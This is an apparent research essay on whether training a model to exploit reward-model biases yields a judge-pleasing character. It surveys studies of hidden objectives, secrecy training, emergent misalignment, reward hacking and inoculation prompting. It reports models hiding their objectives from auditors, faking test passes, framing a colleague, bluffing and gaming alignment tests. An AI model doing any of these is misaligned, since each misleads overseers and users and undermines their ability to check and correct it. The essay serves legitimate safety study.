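The only published results on the direction of the effect are confusing. Marks and colleagues made single features stronger and weaker and compared the probability of the biased text:

steering effect = log P(text, feature stronger) − log P(text, feature weaker)

For some biases, strengthening features about reward-model biases made the behavior much less likely, when features that promote a behavior should make it more likely. The rankings in the paper imply that this happened in three of six examples at the larger of two strengths. One was the held-out habit of complimenting the user in Chinese, for which a bias feature had the third-largest effect of a million features, but in the wrong direction. Marks and colleagues could not explain this and suspected a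 flaw in the method. They announced further work with methods that seemed free of the problem, presumably the transcoder study, in which suppression had the expected effect in all three cases. Until someone explains the reversed effects, the features' names are an unreliable guide to what they do.

Another useful comparison would be with the model after it had read the documents but before fine-tuning, when it knew about the biases but hardly exploited them. Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning most likely created the link between the Assistant and the concept, but the documents are about AI assistants and reward models, so they could have created some of it. If the feature was already active in every dialogue before fine-tuning, constant activity isn't enough to produce the behavior, let alone a want.

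A newer tool describes activations in sentences instead of leaving researchers to interpret features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a system to describe an activation in words and then reconstruct the activation from those words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test on a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same kind of hidden motivation. An auditor with the tool found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it.

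Such a description might include the claim that the Assistant wants a high score, but it would be hard to know whether that claim is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a model to score true descriptions of activations against false ones. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent descriptions with one to four altered claims only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. "The Assistant knows what reward models like" and "the Assistant wants what reward models like" differ by one claim. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims in these tools' descriptions, but also found that training the tools for longer can make them worse at some auditing tasks.

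### Which voices keep the secret

If the secrecy is a trait of the Assistant, other characters that the same network can produce should reveal what they know more readily. Marks and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In one test, the model wrote both sides of a conversation. The simulated user revealed the biases in 1.2% of transcripts (11) and the Assistant in 0.2% (2). If both were equally likely to reveal them, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. These conversations opened with questions about the model's goals or odd habits. When conversations opened with ordinary requests, the simulated user mentioned the biases in only 0.1% of 3,000 transcripts. The researchers suspect that the model recognized the opening questions as an interrogation and wrote a user who already knew what to look for.

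The second method used narration instead of dialogue. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a passage about an assistant with strange habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and had it continue by explaining the cause. In 57 of 500 continuations (11.4%), the cause given was reward-model biases. As a baseline, 2.4% of the texts the model wrote from an empty prompt revealed something about the biases.

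These rates are consistent with a secret that belongs to the Assistant, but the passages being compared differ in more than voice. A passage about an AI that adds chocolate to recipes closely resembles the invented documents, and a model could complete it by recalling them. The Assistant could also be made to reveal the secret in its own voice. When the researchers started its answer with a hidden scratchpad note about what not to mention, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them, about as many as in the narration. A judge-pleasing character might well be more open in a scratchpad it believed the judge could not see, but the secrecy might also be shallow and fail whenever the text starts in an unusual way.

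In the Llama replication, both methods worked before the secrecy training and failed after it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each method 100 times at every stage, and the rate of revelations ended near zero in both the user's voice and the narration. In their example of narration, the earlier model's passage included a reference to reward models penalizing honesty about training. In the later model's passage, the chocolate was presented as an attempt to please users, so the cover story had spread beyond the Assistant's voice.

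Depending on the model and how its developers train it, secrecy can therefore be mainly a trait of one character or extend to the other characters the model plays. Whether the pursuit of scores also belongs to one character is a separate question. A direct test would be to have the model write a user turn that shares a recipe and check whether the recipe contains chocolate.

Getting the model to describe itself has not helped much either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims and trained behaviors to the Llama replication and to the original Llama. It found that Llama's reports about itself are unreliable even without the special training, and that the replication may be unable to recognize its own objective. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) used an add-on trained to make models report their learned behaviors. Across 100 general questions, the replication reported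 16 of the 52 behaviors, including one that nobody had trained directly, but never reported trying to raise a reward model's score. This would be expected if the model had many linked habits and no aim, but the add-on's training could also explain it, because each example was a model with a single implanted behavior and the add-on therefore never learned to report a common cause.

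## Whether exploiting a judge in one way spreads to other conduct

If training had turned Claude 3.5 Haiku's Assistant into a judge-pleasing character, it should also have behaved differently in situations unrelated to the 52 biases. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did not report testing for this. Other researchers have trained models to exploit a judge in one way and then looked for changes in their other behavior. Most used programming tasks, where the judge is a set of automatic tests that a program can pass without solving the problem. Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking.

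A model that cheats on tests could be writing as any of several characters. A judge-pleasing one cheats because cheating scores well, and a malicious one because it doesn't mind doing damage. A careless character takes the quickest route, while an obedient one thinks somebody wanted the cheating. They should behave differently once the circumstances change:

| Character | Nobody is scoring it | Good behavior scores well | Cheating scores well, but the user forbids it |
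|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-pleasing | Has no reason to cheat | Behaves well | Cheats |
| Malicious | Does harm | Does harm where it can | Cheats |
| Careless | Cuts corners | Cuts corners that nobody checks | Often cuts corners anyway |
| Obedient | Does as asked | Does as asked | Stops |

These predictions depend on what the model believes about its situation. A model that believes every question is a test will always behave as if it is being scored, so the behavior in the first column is hard to observe.

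Two experiments from 2024 had already shown that cheating can spread from one kind of task to another. In one, researchers rewarded OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four kinds of multiple-choice task with flawed scoring, such as questions where agreeing with the user scored best. The model then exploited flaws in four other kinds of task 2.6 times as often as before. In its reasoning, it also wrote more often about how a grader would see the answer, as one would expect of a character that wants to please the judge. The other experiment, by Denison and colleagues, showed that rewarding fairly open cheating can lead to some subtler and more elaborate cheating, according to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

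Training on text about reward hacking may have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hubinger and Hu, 2025) as an example of out-of-context generalization.

### From bad advice to a bad character

The clearest evidence that narrow training can change a model's whole character comes from training on plainly bad answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

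Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They tested their models on 44 questions and counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on good advice gave no such answers. *The Persona Selection Model* points out that a malicious or sarcastic person might give wrong medical answers, so training on such answers makes both characters more likely.

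The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that general badness is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. But a judge-pleasing character could also explain this result. If the grader in training always rewarded bad answers, a character that wants high scores might conclude that graders everywhere reward them, and recommend robbing a bank for that reason.

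The model's written reasoning is better evidence for malice than for this explanation. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT when deciding how to answer. After training, the models rewarded for bad advice sometimes mentioned another role instead, such as a "bad boy" persona or AntiGPT.

Wang and colleagues then looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining, and compared each feature's activity before and after training on bad advice. From the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, they selected the ten that most influenced malicious answers. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comic-book villain,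 and weakening it in the badly behaved models suppressed their malicious answers.

Several of the other ten features concern sarcasm, including one for long passages of satirical bad advice. The features also affect different behaviors. Strengthening the toxic persona feature makes the model recommend more crimes but not state more falsehoods, while strengthening a satire feature does increase falsehoods. So the trained models seem to draw on several unpleasant characters, some of which may give bad advice only as a joke.

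OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the features whose activity had fallen. The feature that fell most is also the most active one on the token just before the Assistant's answer begins, close to where Marks and colleagues had found features for reward-model biases. Restoring its activity reduced malicious answers to below 1% in every model tested. Weakening it in ordinary use made answers abstract and whimsical. The training had evidently weakened the usual Assistant as well as strengthened worse characters.

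This is good evidence for the character account of emergent misalignment. The features were found with pretraining text, they represent recognizable kinds of speaker, and changing them changes the model's conduct across many subjects. The misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on correct health advice for 35 steps of four examples each, after which only 0.5% of its answers were still malicious. This is easier to explain if the earlier training shifted the balance between existing characters than if it built a new one. But the character here is malicious or mocking, and neither trait would lead a model to exploit a reward-model bias by, for example, adding chocolate to an omelet.

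### Models that learn to cheat on tests

Cheating on a test resembles the bias experiment more closely than bad advice does, because the model gains by exploiting an error in the judge. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that passed tests by altering them, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. They also studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and cheated about 80% of the time. Both models scored 0% on the 44 questions.

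But they had become less honest. Both more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and GPT-4o also more often invented facts about events after its training data ended. This looks like a judge-pleasing character, since a confident bluff scores well with a judge who can't check it, but a careless character might bluff too. Malice is a poor explanation given the score of zero, although the toxic persona feature had become somewhat more active in GPT-4o.

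In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate cheating on small, mostly harmless tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger's *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives the example of a thank-you note whose grader counts phrases like "grateful". According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the cheating spread to more realistic tasks and more serious exploits, and some, but not all, of the models became misaligned in other ways.

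The strongest result came from Anthropic's November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues used coding tasks from the company's own training and told their models about possible exploits, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the models became misaligned on every evaluation and would cooperate with people who had malicious aims. A character that only wanted to please its judge would have little reason to do this unless it thought the judge approved. Several experiments described here also found that models trained to cheat became more willing to undermine human oversight.

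The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that exploiting a single measure can escalate into severe misconduct. Attempts to repeat the Anthropic result suggest that this escalation does not reliably happen. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute trained four models from the Olmo 3 and gpt-oss families. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described three exploits and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway, so simple obedience to the prompt cannot explain their behavior.

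Their other conduct changed unevenly. In the version that used 70,000 synthetic documents in place of the prompt, one run of the smaller Olmo model gave malicious answers to only 2.5% of general questions like those of Betley and colleagues. But in another test, the same run framed an innocent colleague in 65% of trials. In this test, the model runs an automated trading program, which the firm will expand if it catches one more human manager breaking the rules, and the model can fabricate the evidence. Other Olmo runs with the documents framed the colleague in 15% to 39% of trials.

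A thoroughly malicious character should have shown malice more often on the general questions. Unlike those questions, the trading scenario offers something to gain, because expansion would raise the program's returns. A character that pursues whatever measure of success it is given might frame the colleague and still answer ordinary questions politely. But a ruthless character that wants power would do the same, so the scenario doesn't distinguish between the two.

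Golechha and colleagues also varied a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behavior. With a high penalty, the larger Olmo model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning more often falsely described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, the reasoning discussed the exploit, and they saw more misalignment. They suggest that a model that cheats without discussing the exploit may have memorized it. This would fit the difference between Anna's habits and Ben's aims, since a memorized trick gives little reason for other conduct to change.

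Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, and described the possible exploits in the prompt. The model's misalignment rose at about the time it started to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of exploitable programming tasks, without documents or hints, and let the models find the exploits themselves. The gpt-oss model often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. In one environment designed to have no universal exploit, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet its scores hardly changed on questions about its character and on six evaluations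 from the Anthropic study. The models could still become misaligned, as both did when the researchers trained them on examples of insecure code.

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of exploits and a slight preference for using them, without becoming a different character. One of their explanations is that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to think of many different exploits as one trait, which it may already associate with malicious people. A model that finds its exploits one at a time is less likely to connect them. In the bias experiment, the half million documents about reward-model biases could have linked the biases toward chocolate and camelCase in the same way. But such documents can't be necessary for misalignment, since it also appeared in experiments that used only a prompt. The prompt may have the same effect, because it also gives the exploits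 a common name.

Cheating may also lead to misalignment less often than published results suggest. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce misalignment by rewarding cheating.

### Telling the model that the exploit is wanted

In inoculation prompting, developers write a training prompt that requests or allows the unwanted behavior, then remove that part of the prompt after training. This can test the character account because it changes what an answer implies about its author without changing the answer itself.

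Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a sincere helper cheats 2% of the time when nobody has asked for it and a malicious character cheats 60% of the time. If the prompt asks for cheating, both do it 90% of the time. By the persona selection model's updating rule, each example of cheating changes the odds of malicious to sincere by a factor of:

without the request: 0.60 / 0.02 = 30

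with the request: 0.90 / 0.90 = 1

If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, three independent examples without the request raise them to 2.7 to 1, while three with the request leave them unchanged.

The results mostly agree with this prediction. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues modified training prompts to ask for code that worked only on the given tests. In this and three other settings, their models learned less of the unwanted behavior and kept most of the skills the training was meant to teach. Tan and colleagues, in another 2025 paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, also found that a single added instruction reduces the side effects of fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the method reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in the Anthropic study. Jose and Stastny saw a similar benefit with Llama. When the model was told that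 passing the tests was its only goal and that reward hacking was fine in this case, it cheated just as much but ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat.

This supports the idea that models learn from what an answer implies, but it doesn't show which character the training would have selected without the request to cheat. A judge-pleasing model would cheat even without the request, as a malicious one would, so cheating is evidence of either character only when it wasn't requested.

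The request might also work for a reason that doesn't involve characters, which is that it leaves the model little to learn. Training changes a model more when the model gave the example a low probability. If a model gives the cheating answer probability *p*, the answer's surprisal is −ln *p*. In the numbers above, the surprisal for the sincere helper is about 3.9 without the request and 0.1 with it. Wichers and colleagues found that the best inoculation prompts were those that drew out the behavior most strongly before training. Both explanations predict this, because when the sincere helper is more likely to cheat on request, an example of cheating is weaker evidence against the sincere helper and also has lower surprisal.

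Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same reassurance by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. They then rewarded it for cheating. Before this second stage, the model described reward hacking favorably and defended that view in debate. Afterward, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. On a combined scale, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

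Neither simple explanation predicts this result. The documents made the model learn to cheat sooner, so cheating should have surprised it less and changed it less. And if the model had believed the documents, it should no longer have associated cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an old link between cheating and misconduct, even though they contained arguments against it. A model can evidently repeat and defend a claim without that claim governing what it learns next.

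The documents did work when the link they taught was new to the model. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents in which models that hack their rewards prefer to judge actions by their consequences. Training on these documents or training to cheat had little effect alone, but a model trained on both gave noticeably more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. In the bias experiment, the fictional reward-model biases were also new to Haiku, so the documents had no strong existing link to overcome and could readily have taught it what sort of AI exploits such biases.

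If asking for the exploit makes a model better behaved, forbidding it should make the model behave worse, because cheating then requires open disobedience. Yudelson and Ivanov tested this by telling their models that reward hacking was evil and must never happen. The cheating fell briefly and then returned, but the models became no more misaligned, and their reasoning never mentioned the prohibition. This counts against the character account, unless the models had learned to ignore that part of the prompt. The evidence is also weaker because the prohibition came after the models had started to cheat, when they had less left to learn.

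Inoculation has other limits. Golechha and colleagues found the highest average misalignment with a prompt that asked the model to hack, though they agreed with a commenter that their results were too noisy to conclude much from. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that the unwanted behavior can still appear under unrelated prompts after the request is removed. In such cases the model has learned a behavior that the wrong cue can trigger, which looks more like a habit than a settled character.

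### Caring about the grader without becoming malicious

Yudelson and Ivanov's models scored low on misalignment, but training may still have made them care about the judge, since a judge-pleasing character need not be malicious. Højmark and colleagues provide evidence on this from their test of opposed preferences, which measures how much more a model follows a grader's wishes than somebody else's. They applied it to two reward-hacking models trained at Redwood Research, versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that are apparently the same as Yudelson and Ivanov's.

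When choosing between two ways of building a list in Python, the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat favored it by 86. Kimi changed far less, in line with its weaker tendency to cheat.

The result for gpt-oss is hard to explain by saying that the model had learned a set of exploits. Building a list in a particular style is not a way of cheating, and the model had learned the grader's preferred style only from Højmark and colleagues' documents. It had apparently learned to give more weight to a grader's preferences, at least in programming. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the best evidence that exploiting a judge can make a model more inclined to please judges without making it malicious.

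Yudelson and Ivanov reasonably object to calling this a general aim. They argue that a model with a strong drive for reward should do better wherever there is reward to gain, but their models improved mainly on tasks that resembled their training or had obvious scoring. In one maze task, the model could have found the reward function by searching the files. It seldom looked, but when it did find the function, it exploited it. The model seems to have been willing to cheat for reward but didn't search hard for the chance, perhaps because training had slightly penalized long answers.

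Khursheed and colleagues tested whether training a good character first would prevent the cheating. They used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then trained it on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's exploitable programming tasks, and it still learned to cheat on new programming problems. But on the small written tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, it cheated about half as often as a model trained only on the exploitable tasks.

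In another experiment, the model was rewarded for following the rules and for cheating at the same time. About a quarter of the training consisted of conversations in which a judge rewarded following the rules, some of them about not gaming a measure. The model still cheated on programming problems as much as before. This result fits a judge-pleasing character, which would endorse honesty to a judge that rewarded honesty and cheat where cheating was rewarded. It also fits two unconnected habits, one for conversation and one for programming.

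In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. By the end, in 92% of its harmful answers, the model had reasoned that its rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without character training did this in 34% of its harmful answers. These excuses suggest a character that still thinks of itself as following the rules but has learned which conclusion it is supposed to reach, since a malicious or careless character would have no reason to make them.

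### What broader tests of the bias-trained models would add

Nobody has published this range of tests for Haiku or for its Llama replication. Since the Llama weights are public, outside researchers could run many of them now. They could have the model attempt programming problems whose tests are wrong, answer the 44 questions, and, after failing a task, report on it to a rater who cannot check the work. A judge-pleasing character should cheat and bluff in these situations but give no malicious answers, unless it thought the judge liked them. A model that had only linked the 52 behaviors to one another should cheat, bluff, and give malicious answers no more often than the original Llama.

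Secrecy training complicates the comparison because it taught both Haiku and Llama to give false accounts of their own behavior, which alone could make them more deceptive in general. Testing Llama before and after its secrecy training would therefore be better. Testing a version trained on the same preferred answers, but without the documents, would show whether any change depended on training on what reward models score highly.

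Wang and colleagues' method of comparing a model's features before and after training could also be used on Llama. It might reveal a feature that is active on flatterers and yes-men in ordinary text. Such a feature would stand for a kind of person, as the toxic persona feature does, whereas the features that researchers found in the bias experiment concern a topic, reward-model biases. If strengthening this feature in the original Llama made it cheat on tests, and weakening it in the trained version reduced both the cheating and the color words in Spanish, a shared character would be by far the best explanation. The feature might also show up before any misconduct, as the toxic persona feature did in models trained on data that was only 5% bad.

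## What the experiment shares with ordinary post-training and what it does not

Ordinary assistants might never acquire a judge-pleasing character, even if further tests confirmed that the bias-trained models had one. Whether they do depends on how closely their training resembles the experiment.

Marks and colleagues chose RM-sycophancy because they believe it represents a realistic threat. In their account, developers would like to train a model on a true standard, R*, but have only an imperfect substitute, R, such as human ratings or reward-model scores. A model that knows where R differs from R* may learn to pursue R, even though it knows its developers intended R*.

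Ordinary post-training has the same ingredients. The judge makes systematic errors, the model has read something about such judges, and reward acts on answers without regard to motive. The experiment used these ingredients in much stronger doses and added some of its own:

| Condition | The experiment | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the judge's errors | About 10,000 documents per bias | Scattered papers and posts, often about other reward models |
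| What earns reward | Exploiting biases and keeping them secret | Mostly answers that raters would prefer |
| Source of example answers | A model told to maximize the score | Mostly people or models trying to be helpful |
| When the model reads about the judge | After ordinary post-training | Mostly before it |
| Secrecy | Developers train it deliberately | Developers have no reason to train it |
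| Developers' reaction to exploitation | They encourage it | They try to remove it |

### What a model can know about its judge

There were many invented documents, and they were correct about the trained biases. The researchers built the reward formula from the same list of biases, so a model earned points by acting on the documents' claim about chocolate.

Ordinary models have less evidence to learn from, because real reward models differ, as their opposite reactions to length showed. The five that Fein and colleagues tested agreed more about uncertainty. All of them scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained such a hedge. They also favored some positions in a list of options, though not always the same ones.

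Some of this variation comes from the language models that developers build reward models on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama differ systematically in their values from those built on Google's Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of data. A model trained on text about one kind of reward model could easily be wrong about the other.

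Other biases are too odd to guess. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to suggest features that might explain why some answers scored well. Other models then rewrote answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The researchers kept the features that raised the reward model's score but made the answer worse according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for human readers. They then had a model propose variations on the best candidates and repeated the process. For a leading open-weight reward model from the developer Skywork, this produced 17 candidates, 10 of which passed a final test on new prompts.

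They were most surprised by the reward model's preference for three spaces between words, which they found only because a sampled answer contained a typo. They also found that the same reward model favored lists in how-to guides but not in a broad mixture of requests. To exploit that bias reliably, a model would need to know both that it exists and when it applies.

Such knowledge can also go out of date. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible biases in another reward model, including preferences for needless elaboration and for polished or prestigious language. It then used biases found this way to retrain reward models, which became harder to fool. But removing one bias can strengthen another. When *Reward Bias Substitution* penalized long answers, the language model being trained wrote shorter ones but became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. The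 same paper surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. Having read about a correction would therefore not let a model predict what its current judge rewards.

Accurate knowledge of a reward model's preferences helps a model only if it applies that knowledge during the task. Højmark and colleagues taught each of their invented preferences with about 4,600 documents. In early attempts, models could state a preference when asked but often failed to apply it while programming. The researchers left ordinary text out of the training mixture to make the facts more prominent, but recall remained low on some tasks. An ordinary model reads only a few facts about reward models among an enormous amount of unrelated text, so it should be less likely to apply them unprompted.

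### Order, example answers and secrecy

Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on documents about the biases after its ordinary post-training, so it had learned about them recently, and no later stage rewarded it for being helpful in the usual way. Both circumstances probably made exploitation more likely. But the experiment started with a finished assistant, which presumably already leaned strongly toward sincere help, and the training had to overcome that. The documents also came before the rewards for exploiting biases, just as pretraining comes before post-training in an ordinary model. The unusual order therefore doesn't clearly make the result less relevant.

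The example answers are a bigger departure from ordinary post-training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally, and these answers, which were written to maximize the score, helped make sure that Haiku tried exploiting biases. Developers ordinarily have no reason to provide such examples, although a model may still discover some exploits on its own.

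The secrecy training matters less here because Haiku had started to exploit the held-out biases before that training, and hiding the objective mainly affects how easily developers would notice a judge-pleasing character.

### Rewards that count against sincerity

The most important difference from ordinary post-training is that the experiment rewarded answers a sincere helper would normally avoid, such as putting chocolate in an omelet, asking German users for tips or discouraging sick people from seeing a doctor. Nobody wanted these features, and real reward models would have scored them lower. In the fictional world of the invented documents, researchers had also ruled out the most obvious innocent explanation, that the biases came from human raters' tastes. Such answers suggest that their writer is not a sincere helper, so rewarding them favored almost any other character that would give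 them.

In ordinary training, a sincere helper and a judge-pleaser mostly give the same answer. If a user asks how long to boil an egg, both give a clear and correct time, the helper because the user wants to know and the judge-pleaser because clear, correct answers score well. Rewarding that answer makes it more likely but doesn't favor one character over the other. Højmark and colleagues similarly note that models that pursue reward and models that do what their developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

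This argument isn't entirely reassuring, because if reward cannot select a judge-pleaser, it also cannot remove one. Højmark and colleagues note that the usual remedy for a model with the wrong aim is to train it on a wider range of cases. But a judge-pleaser that correctly anticipates what the judge will reward in each new case will score well on all of them, so the extra training won't push it to change.

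The real biases described above also tend to reward faults a well-meaning person might have, so they favor a long-winded or overconfident helper at least as much as a judge-pleaser.

Training can greatly amplify such a fault even when the model has no information about the judge. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, prepared a small open-weight model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were, and the researchers trained a reward model on those rankings. Reinforcement learning against that reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

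When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But its rankings recorded which answer was better, not why, so the reward model learned to favor the word along with the quality. In a related test where the answers with "AI" were no better than the others, the word did not spread. A simple habit explains these results, so an odd behavior that becomes universal during ordinary training is not, by itself, a sign that the model is trying to please its judge.

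Some real reward-model biases favor insincere answers. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy asked about plausible events that had never happened and compared answers with and without invented details. The details raised the Skywork reward model's score by an average of 2.52 points, although Claude preferred the answers with them only 16% of the time. Under the usual formula for reward models, a gap of that size implies that a rater would choose the answer with invented details 93% of the time. Another such bias favors agreeing with a user who is plainly wrong. A sincere helper who knew better would neither invent details nor agree, so rewarding these answers favors less honest characters. But it favors a careless bluffer or an ordinary flatterer as much as a judge-pleaser.

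### How large the advantage is

The difference between the experiment and ordinary training can be expressed as the number of points by which a judge-pleaser outscores a sincere helper on an average request:

average advantage = share of requests where their answers differ × average score gap on those requests

In the experiment, 55% of the fine-tuning examples exploited at least one bias. This is only a rough measure of how often the two characters would differ. Some of the exploited features, such as writing "the 20th century" instead of "the 1900s", are common in sincere answers too. Suppose, for comparison, that the two characters differ on 2% of requests in ordinary training. That figure is invented, as nobody has measured the real one. If the judge-pleaser scores one point more wherever they differ, its advantage is:

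experiment: 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 points

ordinary training: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 points

The advantage is more than 27 times as large in the experiment. Even this understates the difference, because it assumes that the judge-pleaser always knows what the judge wants. If it is right with probability *p*, gains a point when it is right and loses one when it is wrong, the formula becomes:

average advantage = share of requests × (2p − 1)

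A judge-pleaser that guesses the judge's preferences correctly 60% of the time has an advantage of only 0.004 points in ordinary training, and one that guesses no better than chance has none. When it guesses wrong, it might pad its answers for a judge that marks long answers down.

To see what such advantages do over time, suppose that each round of training multiplies the odds of judge-pleaser to helper by e^(0.1 × advantage), and that these odds start at 1 to 999. The number of rounds needed to make the two equally likely is then:

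| Case | Requests where they differ | How often the judge-pleaser is right | Advantage in points | Rounds to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 55% | 100% | 0.55 | About 130 |
| Ordinary, judge fully known | 2% | 100% | 0.02 | About 3,500 |
| Ordinary, judge well known | 2% | 90% | 0.016 | About 4,300 |
| Ordinary, judge poorly known | 2% | 60% | 0.004 | About 17,000 |

The number of rounds depends on the invented learning rate and starting odds, so only the ratios between the rows mean much. Those ratios also depend on the 2%. The two characters could differ far more often in programming, where a faulty test may reward code that doesn't work.

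### Small advantages over long training

The table also suggests an objection to the argument, because even a tiny advantage could make a judge-pleaser likely if developers train for long enough. In every ordinary case, this would take a finite amount of training, and commercial training can last much longer than the experiment's 100 rounds of reinforcement learning.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning supports this objection. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from where it started. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the standard formula for where such training would end if it ran to completion:

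final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, training eventually multiplies the odds of one answer over another that scores one point lower by e², or about 7.4. This factor doesn't depend on how often the request comes up. If the two characters rarely differ, training only takes longer to reach it.

Rare examples can also have a large effect when the rest are neutral, as the few cost-saving examples did in the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues. Ordinary training may be similar, since most of its examples fit both a sincere helper and a judge-pleaser. But the cost-saving examples all pointed to the same simple motive, while the answers in ordinary training that point to a judge-pleaser also fit flatterers, bluffers and people who write too much.

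Stronger models are also likely to have more information about how they are judged. Researchers now publish lists of reward-model biases, and later models may be trained on them. In programming, a model may not need that information, because the tests for its code are often described in the task or stored in its files. Højmark and colleagues expect models' growing awareness of their own situation to make reward-seeking strategies easier to find. They also report that intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 increasingly followed the grader during one training run, as would be expected if the advantage of doing so accumulated.

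However, the formula for where training ends describes a model's answers, and a model can produce the higher-scoring answers without changing character. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that the motives developers intended could survive if a few unintended ones cover the cases where the intended ones score badly. For example, a sincerely helpful model might learn to flatter people about their poems and otherwise stay the same. A model that aims to please the judge would then no longer outscore it on poems.

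A judge-pleaser therefore keeps its advantage only where it knows what the judge wants and the helper has not yet learned a suitable habit. If habits cover nine-tenths of the requests on which the two originally differed, the share of requests on which they differ falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the 3,500 rounds in the table become 35,000. This share would keep shrinking if the training tasks stayed the same, but developers keep adding new kinds of task, and on each one the judge-pleaser's general aim may again score higher than the helper's habits. The outcome depends on whether models learn habits faster than developers introduce new situations, and nobody knows which is faster in commercial training.

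Developers also test their models before release and retrain those that behave badly, so a model that openly exploits its judge may score well in training and still never reach users. Marks and colleagues instead adjusted their training until the model reliably exploited biases. But testing is less useful against a judge-pleasing model. As Højmark and colleagues warn, such a model may do well on alignment tests because it is trying to do well on them, and developers who use those tests to choose among models could end up favoring it.

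### Possibility and frequency

The experiment shows that a commercial assistant can learn to exploit errors in its judge that it has only read about. Anyone who holds that reward can strengthen only the specific behaviors that earn it has to explain this result. If the character account is right, the experiment also shows that training can select a judge-pleasing character.

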